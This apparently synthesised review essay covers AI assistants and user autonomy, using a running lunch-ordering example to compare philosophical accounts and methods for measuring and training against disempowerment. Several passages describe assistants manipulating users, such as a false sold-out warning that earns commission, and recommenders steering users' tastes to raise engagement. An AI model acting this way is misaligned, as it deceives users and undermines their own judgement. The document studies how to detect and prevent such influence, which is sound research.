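Manipulation is a problem for accounts of autonomy based on endorsement. If an assistant has spent a year telling a user that routine suits her, she may sincerely endorse the routine. Frankfurt's account also seems to imply that an addict who wants to follow a craving acts autonomously. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) admit in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this may look implausible.

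Other philosophers, including John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, ask whether a person grasps the relevant reasons for acting and can respond to them. The woman passes this test if she would notice and change the order when, for example, the café doubled its price, a doctor advised her to eat less salt, or a colleague held a farewell lunch. In a year when no such reason comes up, the assistant's record is perfect whether or not she would have noticed one. Even if she has good reason to eat something else on five of 200 working days, an assistant that ignores all five is right 97.5% of the time.

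This test can identify some cases of manipulation that a test of endorsement would miss, but someone has to decide which reasons count, which can be criticised as paternalistic. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that it is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between influences that destroy a person's autonomy and ordinary causes of behaviour.

A third account comes from medical ethics. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) takes two conditions for autonomy from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action. If the woman chose the standing order in January from a full menu, the later salads carry out her intention. She has a weaker claim to have chosen them if the app switched the order on by default and she never noticed the setting.

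Varshney considers it evident that recommender systems deprive people of liberty, and often of agency too, because users rarely give informed consent. The claim about liberty seems too strong, because an influence isn't controlling if people can easily reject it, as most did with the "ideal" articles in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment. The point about consent is better, since many online services require people to accept all their terms or go without the service.

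All three accounts focus on the individual, but her autonomy also depends on the options available to her. If the assistant can order from only four partner cafés, she has fewer opportunities to act on her aims, however carefully she reflects on them.

The same 200 salad orders could therefore count as autonomous under every account or none of them. The order history doesn't show whether she endorses the arrangement, would respond to a reason to change it, or ever agreed to it.

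### Nuisance, dependence, manipulation and value change

The table separates four faults that people often treat as one when they complain about predictive assistants. All four could occur with the same correct prediction, for example that a user will choose a salad.

| Problem | What happens at lunch | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The assistant asks her to confirm the salad during a meeting | She dismisses the message or complains |
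| Dependence | The service fails, and she no longer knows what nearby cafés sell, so she skips lunch | Taking the assistant away for a while |
| Manipulation | The assistant falsely warns that the salad is nearly sold out, because the café pays commission | Comparing what the company knows with what it tells her |
| Value change | After a year of eating at her desk, she cares less about lunch with colleagues | Asking about her aims before, during and after the year |

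A nuisance wastes a user's attention but leaves the decision with her. Dependence is more serious, though people also depend on glasses and trains without losing control of their lives. Dependence on an assistant threatens a user's autonomy when she can no longer refuse the assistant's terms, or no longer knows enough to tell when it is wrong.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, so the person can't take the influence into account. Persuasion openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes acceptable alternatives. The false warning is manipulation by this definition because it works only while the woman doesn't know why she received it.

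In *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of personalised robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting a person's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives, rather than what the person would want on reflection. They say influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal.

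An influence can meet one definition but not the other. If the assistant secretly makes cakes harder to find because the woman has said she wants to eat less sugar, its influence is hidden but serves her goal. An openly labelled advert that plays on her tiredness at the end of a long day serves the advertiser, though it hides little. Hiddenness is the more useful test for an outsider, because it is easier to check what the company disclosed than what the woman would want on reflection. But disclosure isn't a complete defence, since warnings about bias made no difference in the experiments on autocomplete and opinions.

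An attempt at manipulation can also fail. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to have others respect one's autonomy. If the woman has learned to ignore false warnings about stock, the app doesn't control what she eats for lunch, but the company has still treated her as someone to exploit.

Value change needs a different test, because a change in what someone cares about isn't wrong in itself. Ammann asks whether the person can still direct and correct the change. Suppose the woman comes to prefer quiet lunches. The change passes if she can see how it happened, try eating with her colleagues again, and return to her old habit. The change is more doubtful if the assistant has filled her free lunch hours with meetings and her colleagues have stopped inviting her.

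The test is hard to apply by observing behaviour, since people who leave a change in place may either not want to reverse it or no longer be able to. The influence may also have removed their wish to reverse it.

Changes of this kind matter more when people ask for advice about careers or relationships. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to turn to assistants when they make long-term plans or choose life goals, and think this could influence who people want to be and who they become. It could therefore affect self-actualisation, a person's development towards who they want to be. An assistant that only helped the woman train as a nurse would support an aim she already had. If it had also suggested nursing, it would have influenced her aim as well as her progress, so she couldn't judge its influence just by how well her training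 was going.

Gabriel and colleagues also see possible benefits, including practical help, creative stimulation and, within limits, emotional support. They argue that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and not be based on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

Labels can also affect how people see themselves. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a loop in which a recommender assigns someone to a category, shows them more of what fits it, and so makes the category more central to their identity. For example, someone who listened to a little jazz may come to think of herself as a jazz fan, though she might be right and grateful to have found out.

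### The case for delegation

Someone who had to think carefully about every lunch, route and reply would have little time for anything else. Saving ten minutes on each of 220 working days would give the woman about 37 hours a year, which she could spend on a decision that matters more to her. Letting the assistant choose her salad may therefore be one of her more autonomous choices.

In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou give a similar reason for letting an assistant skip small steps. Someone who asks an assistant when to leave for a meeting doesn't have to open their email, find the address and copy it into a map, so they avoid distractions along the way. They also lose some hands-on experience of how these steps fit together. Whether that matters depends on what they would need to do if the answer were wrong.

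Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that recommendation filters can help people with limited time make decisions in line with their own goals, and introduce them to things they would not have considered. A recommender's model of someone's tastes might even be more accurate than their own, because people often misjudge themselves. Relying on a trustworthy source can also be a way of responding well to reasons, since nobody can check everything alone.

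Bonicalzi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that autonomy requires freedom from every outside influence. Nobody chooses entirely independently, though critics of recommenders sometimes use such a person as their comparison. Realistically, someone who doesn't get the assistant's salad suggestion may eat whatever is nearest the office door.

*Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (2025) uses Daniel Dennett's account of autonomy as self-control. Recommenders can increase self-control by filtering information, but they can also act as a remote control that reduces a person's freedom to do otherwise. For example, a filter that hides restaurants that serve nuts from someone with an allergy increases that person's self-control. If it also hides every restaurant that doesn't pay commission, it reduces their freedom to do otherwise as well.

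Losing a skill isn't always a loss of autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. The paper also doesn't treat deference as a problem in itself.

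These arguments suggest conditions under which delegation stays autonomous. The first is informed consent, which covers only what the person knew about. If the woman agreed to a salad from one café, she has not agreed to let the company switch to a cheaper supplier later. Someone who delegates more consequential decisions needs to know more, such as who pays the company and which options it leaves out.

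Delegation should also be reversible. The woman should be able to stop an unwanted order before it goes through, without losing her data or working through six menus. A resignation letter is harder to take back than a salad order, so the assistant has more reason to ask before sending the letter.

Finally, the person needs to keep enough skill to notice a mistake and take over. For example, she should be able to read a menu and know roughly what lunch costs, though she doesn't have to cook. Andriella and colleagues distinguish support that makes someone more able to act from substitution that replaces their judgement. They also point out that withdrawing a robot can leave people who relied on it less able or confident, so its designers should plan how to rebuild those people's independence.

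### Asking people whether they feel in control

One way to measure autonomy is to ask people about it. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) studied the sense of agency, which is the experience of initiating one's own actions. They surveyed 120 people in the United States who had each spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week. Each participant named three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control, for a total of 720 answers.

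Recommendations and autoplay were the main features that made people feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. One participant also said that notifications from particular channels gave them control, because they did not have to keep checking for new videos.

The researchers then held design sessions with 13 YouTube users, who sketched changes and assessed alternative versions of the app. They wanted more control when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking from a recipe, but preferred to let the app take over when they only wanted to relax. People therefore don't always mind feeling less in control, and an assistant that asked the woman to choose among 40 salads might give her more control than she wants.

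The survey asked for people's judgements afterwards, not their feelings while they used the app. It can identify features that users associate with losing control, but it doesn't show how those features changed their behaviour. The participants were experienced users recruited through an online work platform, and a larger share of them were men than in the general population.

Varshney suggests a more general questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It covers how far people act in line with their values, how interested they are in their own experiences, and how susceptible they are to control by others. The index measures a lasting trait in an individual, but researchers have also averaged scores across users to assess technologies for older adults. To assess a lunch assistant this way, they would need to randomly assign people to use it or not and compare scores over time. Otherwise,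 a high average might only mean that independent people had chosen to use the assistant.

### Testing how assistants respond

Researchers can also examine what an assistant does. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. They tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour they consider supportive of agency, with 500 simulated messages for each.

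| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision, and plans to act on the answer | 39.2% |
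| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, but not the answer itself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and deducting for faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result but did not want it explained directly. One reply explained it anyway. The model deducted seven points for giving the answer, five for requiring no thought from the student, four for asking no guiding questions and two for giving no direction for further learning, a total of 18, so the reply scored zero. Another reply, which suggested an experiment the student could try, scored ten.

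A single score for autonomy would be misleading because a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored 59.5% on deferring important decisions, but only 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation, the lowest of any developer. xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% on the same two tests. An assistant that readily challenges its users may protect them from a hasty decision, but it may also challenge a harmless preference. If the woman told it that she values eating the same salad every day, arguing for more variety would not support her agency.

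Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general model improvements to increase support for agency.

To check o3's scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. An individual rater's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. This suggests that o3 was a reasonable judge and that people disagree considerably about which replies support agency.

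Some tests assume answers to disputed questions. A user who has thought about a job offer for a month may want a straight recommendation, and an assistant that withholds it could be less helpful without making her more autonomous. Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to try to maximise its scores. The simulated messages were in English. Each received a single reply, so the tests can't detect an assistant that gradually takes over someone's decisions.

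### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mainly measured the potential for each problem.

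They compare this potential to a patient's position. A doctor controls access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands an illness, which creates a risk of disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write every message to a partner risks their own autonomy, even if the messages express exactly what the user means.

One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to weaken the user's autonomy. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort the user's view of reality, often by confirming a false belief. It applied to 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in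 under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

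The rates also depend on the classifier's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but an error of one level can still turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because severe cases are so rare, even a small error rate could distort their count. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in 1.5 million, compared with the roughly 1,140 that 0.076% represents. The study gives good evidence that these patterns exist in real use, but its percentages are rough and may differ for other assistants.

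It also shows that users don't reliably give lower ratings to conversations that put them at risk. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs also gave higher ratings than average. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it.

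Another test used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that Anthropic's reward model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. Training on this reward model might not make the problem much worse, but it would do little to correct it.

### When a loss of autonomy looks like success

People's sense of control can be wrong in either direction. YouTube users can switch autoplay off, yet many still feel it takes control away from them. Conversely, when an assistant in Yang's experiment swapped participants' cancellation letter for a suspension, they didn't rate it as any more likely to question their decision. People notice a video starting by itself more easily than an option that never appears.

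Product measures have a similar weakness. Andriella and colleagues argue that behaviour that weakens autonomy, such as anticipating needs, simplifying choices and reducing effort, tends to count as success when a company measures engagement, compliance or efficiency. If a robot keeps completing a task that an older person could do alone, the person may stop trying, but the robot's records would show an improvement because the task gets done faster.

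Accurate prediction can also hide a loss of autonomy. A system that learns mainly from behaviour that fits what it already assumes about a user can seem accurate, and grow more confident, even when those assumptions are out of date. Andriella and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and on workshop debates about robots, so it shows how companies could miss a loss of autonomy but doesn't establish how often they do.

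The table returns to the salad and compares two imaginary users after 200 lunches.

| Measure | A user who still decides | A user who has stopped deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Orders accepted | 200 | 200 |
| Time saved per order | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Feels in control | Yes | Yes |
| Notices that the price has doubled | The same day | Three weeks later |
| Orders lunch when the service is down | Easily | With difficulty |

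Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring autonomy, confidence and retained skill over time, alongside immediate results. For the lunch assistant, researchers could switch the service off for a week and see how well people managed without it. With users' consent, they could also occasionally propose an order that conflicts with a stated aim and count how many people correct it before it goes through. If the share who corrected it fell from 90% in the first month to 40% after a year, people would have become less able or less inclined to check the assistant, even if they had accepted every ordinary order and still felt in control. A user who has stopped checking salads may still check a bank transfer carefully, so researchers would need to test decisions with different stakes before concluding that she had lost autonomy and not just interest in lunch.

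## Training and design methods that serve considered interests

If the lunch company runs these tests and finds that its users correct fewer and fewer of the orders that conflict with their aims, it could remind them to check. It could also train the assistant so that fewer such orders reach them, most directly by changing what it learns to predict.

### Training on survey answers

A company can ask people whether they are satisfied. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe how the Chinese company Kuaishou did this on a live short-video service. In a small box below some videos, Kuaishou asked "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers could tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

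The box interrupts people, so the company showed it on only about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of these questions got a response. A million views therefore produced a million records of watch time but fewer than 100 answers. If developers simply mixed the two, the answers would have almost no effect on training.

Li and colleagues gave the answers their own part of the model. The main part learns from behaviour, as before. The survey part learns to score videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't, and its errors don't directly change the main part. Training minimises:

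total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

The alignment error is high when the main part's ranking conflicts with the survey answers. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The main part still produces the final ranking, so the answers adjust the behavioural target without replacing it.

For seven days, the researchers compared this system with the existing one in two parts of the service, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

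| Measure | Change in the first part | Change in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the survey | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfaction in the survey | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

The improvements are small, but they come from real users of a large service. Because watch time rose too, the method is easy for a company to adopt, but the test can't show what Kuaishou would do if satisfaction and watch time conflicted.

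The researchers checked the answers against behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called dissatisfying. This is reassuring, but answers that always matched behaviour would add no information. They are most useful when they differ from it, such as when someone watches a video to the end and then calls it a waste of time.

### Who answers, and when

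The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a service asks 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 occasional users whether they were satisfied with a video. Of the heavy users, 90% are satisfied and 3% answer. Of the occasional users, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. The service gets 150 answers from heavy users and 50 from occasional ones, and 80% of all the answers are "satisfied", although only 70% of the users it asked are satisfied.

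Li and colleagues cite earlier work that corrects this bias by weighting each answer by one divided by the chance of getting it. Each heavy user's answer then counts 33 times and each occasional user's 100 times, which gives 70%. The correction fails if satisfied people are more likely to answer than dissatisfied people within the same group, because the company doesn't know how those who didn't answer felt. Kuaishou's box also appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or half the video, so people who swiped away at once had no chance to complain.

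Kuaishou designed its question to measure the immediate experience. The woman could truthfully tap "satisfied" under her eleventh video at one in the morning and regret the whole session at breakfast. The experiment on actual and ideal preferences showed that people can enjoy one article more and feel better off after reading another. A service could ask the next day about one video chosen at random from the night before, or ask about a dinner a month later.

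Delayed questions would probably get even fewer answers, and companies need many answers to measure small changes in satisfaction. A rise from 50% to 50.5% satisfied would be statistically significant only with roughly 77,000 answers in each group. At Kuaishou's response rate, that takes more than 770 million video views per group. A large video service can collect that many answers, but an assistant that suggests one dinner an evening would struggle to.

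A good target also doesn't determine whether an assistant should suggest anything. Uğurel and Yabe's two rules for staying silent can give different results for the same outing. A restaurant with an 85% chance of being worth the journey passes a rule that requires 80%. But if the café downstairs would have been better by 3 points, the restaurant fails a rule that allows at most 1 point of expected regret. Software can rarely check for regret, because there is no record of how the alternative would have turned out.

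### Forecasting how a recommender will change people

A satisfied answer doesn't reveal whether the service suited the person's tastes or changed them. Micah Carroll and Stuart Russell, who emphasise different dangers in recommenders, both worked on a way to estimate such changes before a company releases a new system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the person is the sum of the products:

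uₜ · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

For example, let the two numbers stand for richness and novelty. If the woman's preferences are (0.8, 0.1) and a burger is (1, 0), the burger is worth 0.8 to her.

Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the method infers them from logs of what a recommender offered and what people picked. A neural network estimates someone's current preferences from their history. The method then predicts their next pick by assuming that the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to them. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted picks match the real ones.

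The trained network can then stand in for the user of a recommender that doesn't exist yet. The new recommender offers a list, the network simulates a pick, and the software adds that pick to the history and updates its estimate of the person's preferences. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how the new recommender would change people's tastes.

Developers still have to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They name a few "safe" ones and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe course is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen under a random recommender, which they call a natural shift. They would ideally want to know how the tastes of someone who could see everything on offer would develop, and random lists are a rough substitute. The distance from a safe course is:

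D = Σₜ E [ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here xₜ is the item the person picks at time t under the new recommender, uₜ is their preferences at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what their preferences would have been on the safe course. E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose that with random suggestions the woman's preferences would by now be (0.3, 0.5). The burger would then have a value of 0.3 to her instead of 0.8, so each burger she picks adds 0.5 to the distance, and 20 burgers add 10.

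Developers can also train a recommender to keep this distance small by having it maximise:

E [ xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ × (xₜ · u₀) + ν₂ × (xₜ · uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ) ]

An item now scores well only if it would also have appealed to the person as they were at the start (u₀) and as they would have become if given random suggestions. The weights of these two terms are ν₁ and ν₂, and the researchers weighted all three terms equally.

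They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All the users' preferences started near 130 degrees and drifted towards whatever the recommender made convenient. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows session totals averaged across users. The long-horizon recommenders plan for the whole session, unlike the myopic ones.

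| Value of the items users picked | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under their current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under their preferences with random suggestions | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

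On the total score, the ordinary long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The ordinary long-horizon recommender had the most engaged users, but it had shifted their tastes into one small region. By the end, their choices had negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

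The penalised recommender did well on the total partly because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. Its loss of engagement is more informative, at about 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon recommender. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

These recommenders trained on the simulated users. A company would have to rely on the network's imitation of its users, so the researchers also trained recommenders on that imitation. The penalised one then scored 15.52 and the ordinary one 3.36. The network's estimates put the two in the right order, but its estimate for the ordinary one was 7.17, more than double the true score. Such estimates could help a company choose between two recommenders, but they could also make a harmful one seem acceptable.

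The simulation involved no real people, and the researchers designed it to reward manipulation. The method also depends on the rule it assumes for how people choose. If that rule treats every burger order as a sign of what the woman values, the estimate of her preferences will include her impulses.

The penalty also blocks welcome change. Suppose the assistant introduces the woman to Georgian food, and she comes to love it. A Georgian dinner is now worth 0.9 to her, but would have been worth 0.2 after a winter of random suggestions, so each one adds 0.7 to the distance, more than the burgers did. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will fall on some harmless recommenders. Developers could add discovering a cuisine she loves to the list, but they would need a way to distinguish it from getting hooked on burgers.

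### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach lets people's tastes change but stops the system from gaining by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something "delicate" if developers can't easily say what it should be and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

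A system has an incentive to control a delicate thing when its actions affect that thing and the thing affects its score. A path-specific objective removes this route from the score. When training evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the person's preferences had developed the way they would have under some default action:

score of an action = reward from the action, given the preferences that would have followed the default

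Suppose the assistant suggests ten dinners a month and is scored on how many the woman accepts over two months. It can vary the dinners or suggest only burgers, which bore her at first but then change her tastes.

| Strategy | Accepted in month 1 | Accepted in month 2, with her tastes as they become | Accepted in month 2, with her tastes under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied dinners | 6 | 6 | 6 |
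| Only burgers | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Ordinary long-term training favours burgers, which get 14 acceptances to variety's 12. The path-specific objective doesn't count the extra acceptances that come from changing her, so burgers drop to 10 and it favours variety.

But suppose she would accept seven burgers a month even with her original tastes. Burgers then score 14 under the path-specific objective too, so the assistant suggests only burgers and her tastes still narrow. This narrowing is a side effect, and nothing in the objective discourages it. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning unlikely to change for the worse by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people think critically about what they read. But they also imagine a person who happens to be most interested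 in the articles that would radicalise them.

A toy example in the paper shows how such a system responds to changes it didn't plan. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Going the long way earns 1 point, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. The path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent goes the long way. If a random move by the agent knocks the person into the river anyway, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a dinner assistant trained this way wouldn't try to narrow the woman's tastes, but if they did narrow, it would serve the narrower tastes.

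The researchers also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which readers grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but readers' loyalty as something the service could fairly earn. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time, but considerable drift remained. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, so in this simulation good predictions alone were enough to change readers' interests.

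The score is also hard to calculate. Developers need to know how the woman would respond next month if the assistant had suggested burgers all this month but her tastes had developed as if it hadn't. Nobody can run that experiment on her, so developers have to simulate her or use a shortcut, such as holding her preferences at their starting point.

### Assistants that ask before they act

All these methods use existing answers or behaviour to estimate what people want, but an assistant can also ask for more information. Researchers study this with assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and an assistant share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The assistant gives each possible goal a probability and updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

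*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with ordinary training on human ratings, which rewards a single highly rated reply and so discourages the assistant from asking questions. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant does not raise its score by misleading them into approval.

The assistant still has to interpret people correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant learns from a person's action depends on its assumptions about how that person usually behaves. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman wants a burger, and she ignores its message. If it assumes that she ignores 10% of welcome messages and 90% of unwelcome ones, its estimate falls to 10%. If it knows that she ignores 60% of welcome messages because she is often on her bicycle, its estimate falls only to 40%.

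An assistant that is unsure can defer by proposing an action and letting the person stop it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the woman wants the burger, which would be worth 4 to her, and a 40% chance that she would regret it, which would be worth −8. Ordering it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8. If the assistant proposes the burger and she stops every order she would regret, the value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses this kind of game with people who don't always choose well. If the woman approves half of the orders she would regret, the value falls to 0.8. If she approves everything without checking, it is −0.8 again, so deferring to her is no safer than ordering without asking.

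Questions also take up people's time, so an assistant should ask one only when it is worthwhile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the expected value of asking with that of acting immediately. A language model lists what the user might mean, simulates how they would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action.

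Suppose the woman writes "get me dinner", and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that she means a burger and a 40% chance that she means a curry. The right dinner is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 2. Answering a question takes away 1 point, and so does correcting an order.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Orders a burger that she can't change | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
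| Asks first | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Orders a burger, and she corrects every mistake | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 |
| Orders a burger, and she corrects 70% of mistakes | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2) = 8.76 |

If she can't change the order, the answer is worth 3.2 to her, so the assistant should ask unless the burden of being asked is greater than that. If she reliably corrects mistakes, it should go ahead without asking, because she then has to step in on only 40% of evenings. But if she misses three mistakes in ten, it should ask.

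The calculation also rules out pointless questions. Asking whether she likes burgers for the taste or the price might teach the assistant a lot about her, but the answer wouldn't change tonight's order. An assistant that chooses questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty can still ask it.

In a simulated household, assistants had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In another test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification when users could correct its answers afterwards, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less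 clarification the longer they reasoned, perhaps because they used the extra reasoning to refine an answer to the wrong question.

Language models simulated the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and the researchers have yet to test it with real users, who may find a question more tiresome than the formula assumes.

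People also differ in how much they mind being asked questions. In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, preferences included rules like "always ask before purchases over $50". Their assistant adapts to such preferences on the user's own device by adjusting the model's internal activity, without retraining the model or sending the data to a server.

Asking works best when people have a settled goal and can state it. In the game behind REVOIR, the user's intention stays the same throughout, so the assistant can't gain by changing it. The woman's aims may well change over a winter of dinners, and someone then has to decide whether the assistant should serve the aims she had in November or the ones she has in March.

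### Leaving decisions to the user

An assistant might avoid guessing people's goals altogether and try to keep their options open. Researchers call a person's ability to bring about changes they want empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it for someone who is writing text or code as:

empowerment = I(next action; future text | text so far)

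I is mutual information, which here measures how much the person's next action affects what follows. It can't exceed the action's entropy, or unpredictability. If everyone would type the same next word, typing it gives the writer no influence over the result, so the assistant may as well type it. When the next word is hard to predict, the writer probably has a decision to make, and the assistant should stop.

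Their method, Empower, trains an assistant on the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Suppose the woman starts a message to a friend, and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. The chance that all three are right is 0.81. The fourth word is the day they will meet, and the most likely day has a probability of 0.3, which lowers the combined probability to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes three words and leaves her to pick the day.

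Eighteen people tried Empower on programming problems, along with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
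| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that participants accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. A company that counted accepted suggestions would have kept the assistant most participants liked less. Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

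In tests with a language model as the programmer, Empower on average nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with ordinary training on the same data. All the experiments used competitive programming, where a person's goal is clear and an unwanted suggestion is easy to ignore.

The method's main assumption is weaker outside programming. Ellis and colleagues expect assistants to identify actions that a person would predictably take, then take them automatically. In autumn, when the woman was equally likely to order any of four dishes, an assistant that acts only above a probability of 0.8 would have left the choice to her. By spring, she orders the burger 85% of the time, so it would order one for her. As her habits narrow, she gets to make fewer decisions. Predictable steps can also be important, such as pressing "send" on a resignation letter.

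*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that empowers a single user can also take options away from bystanders. For example, an assistant that reserves the office's only quiet room every afternoon, in case its user needs it, keeps her options open but prevents her colleagues from using the room.

### How the methods compare

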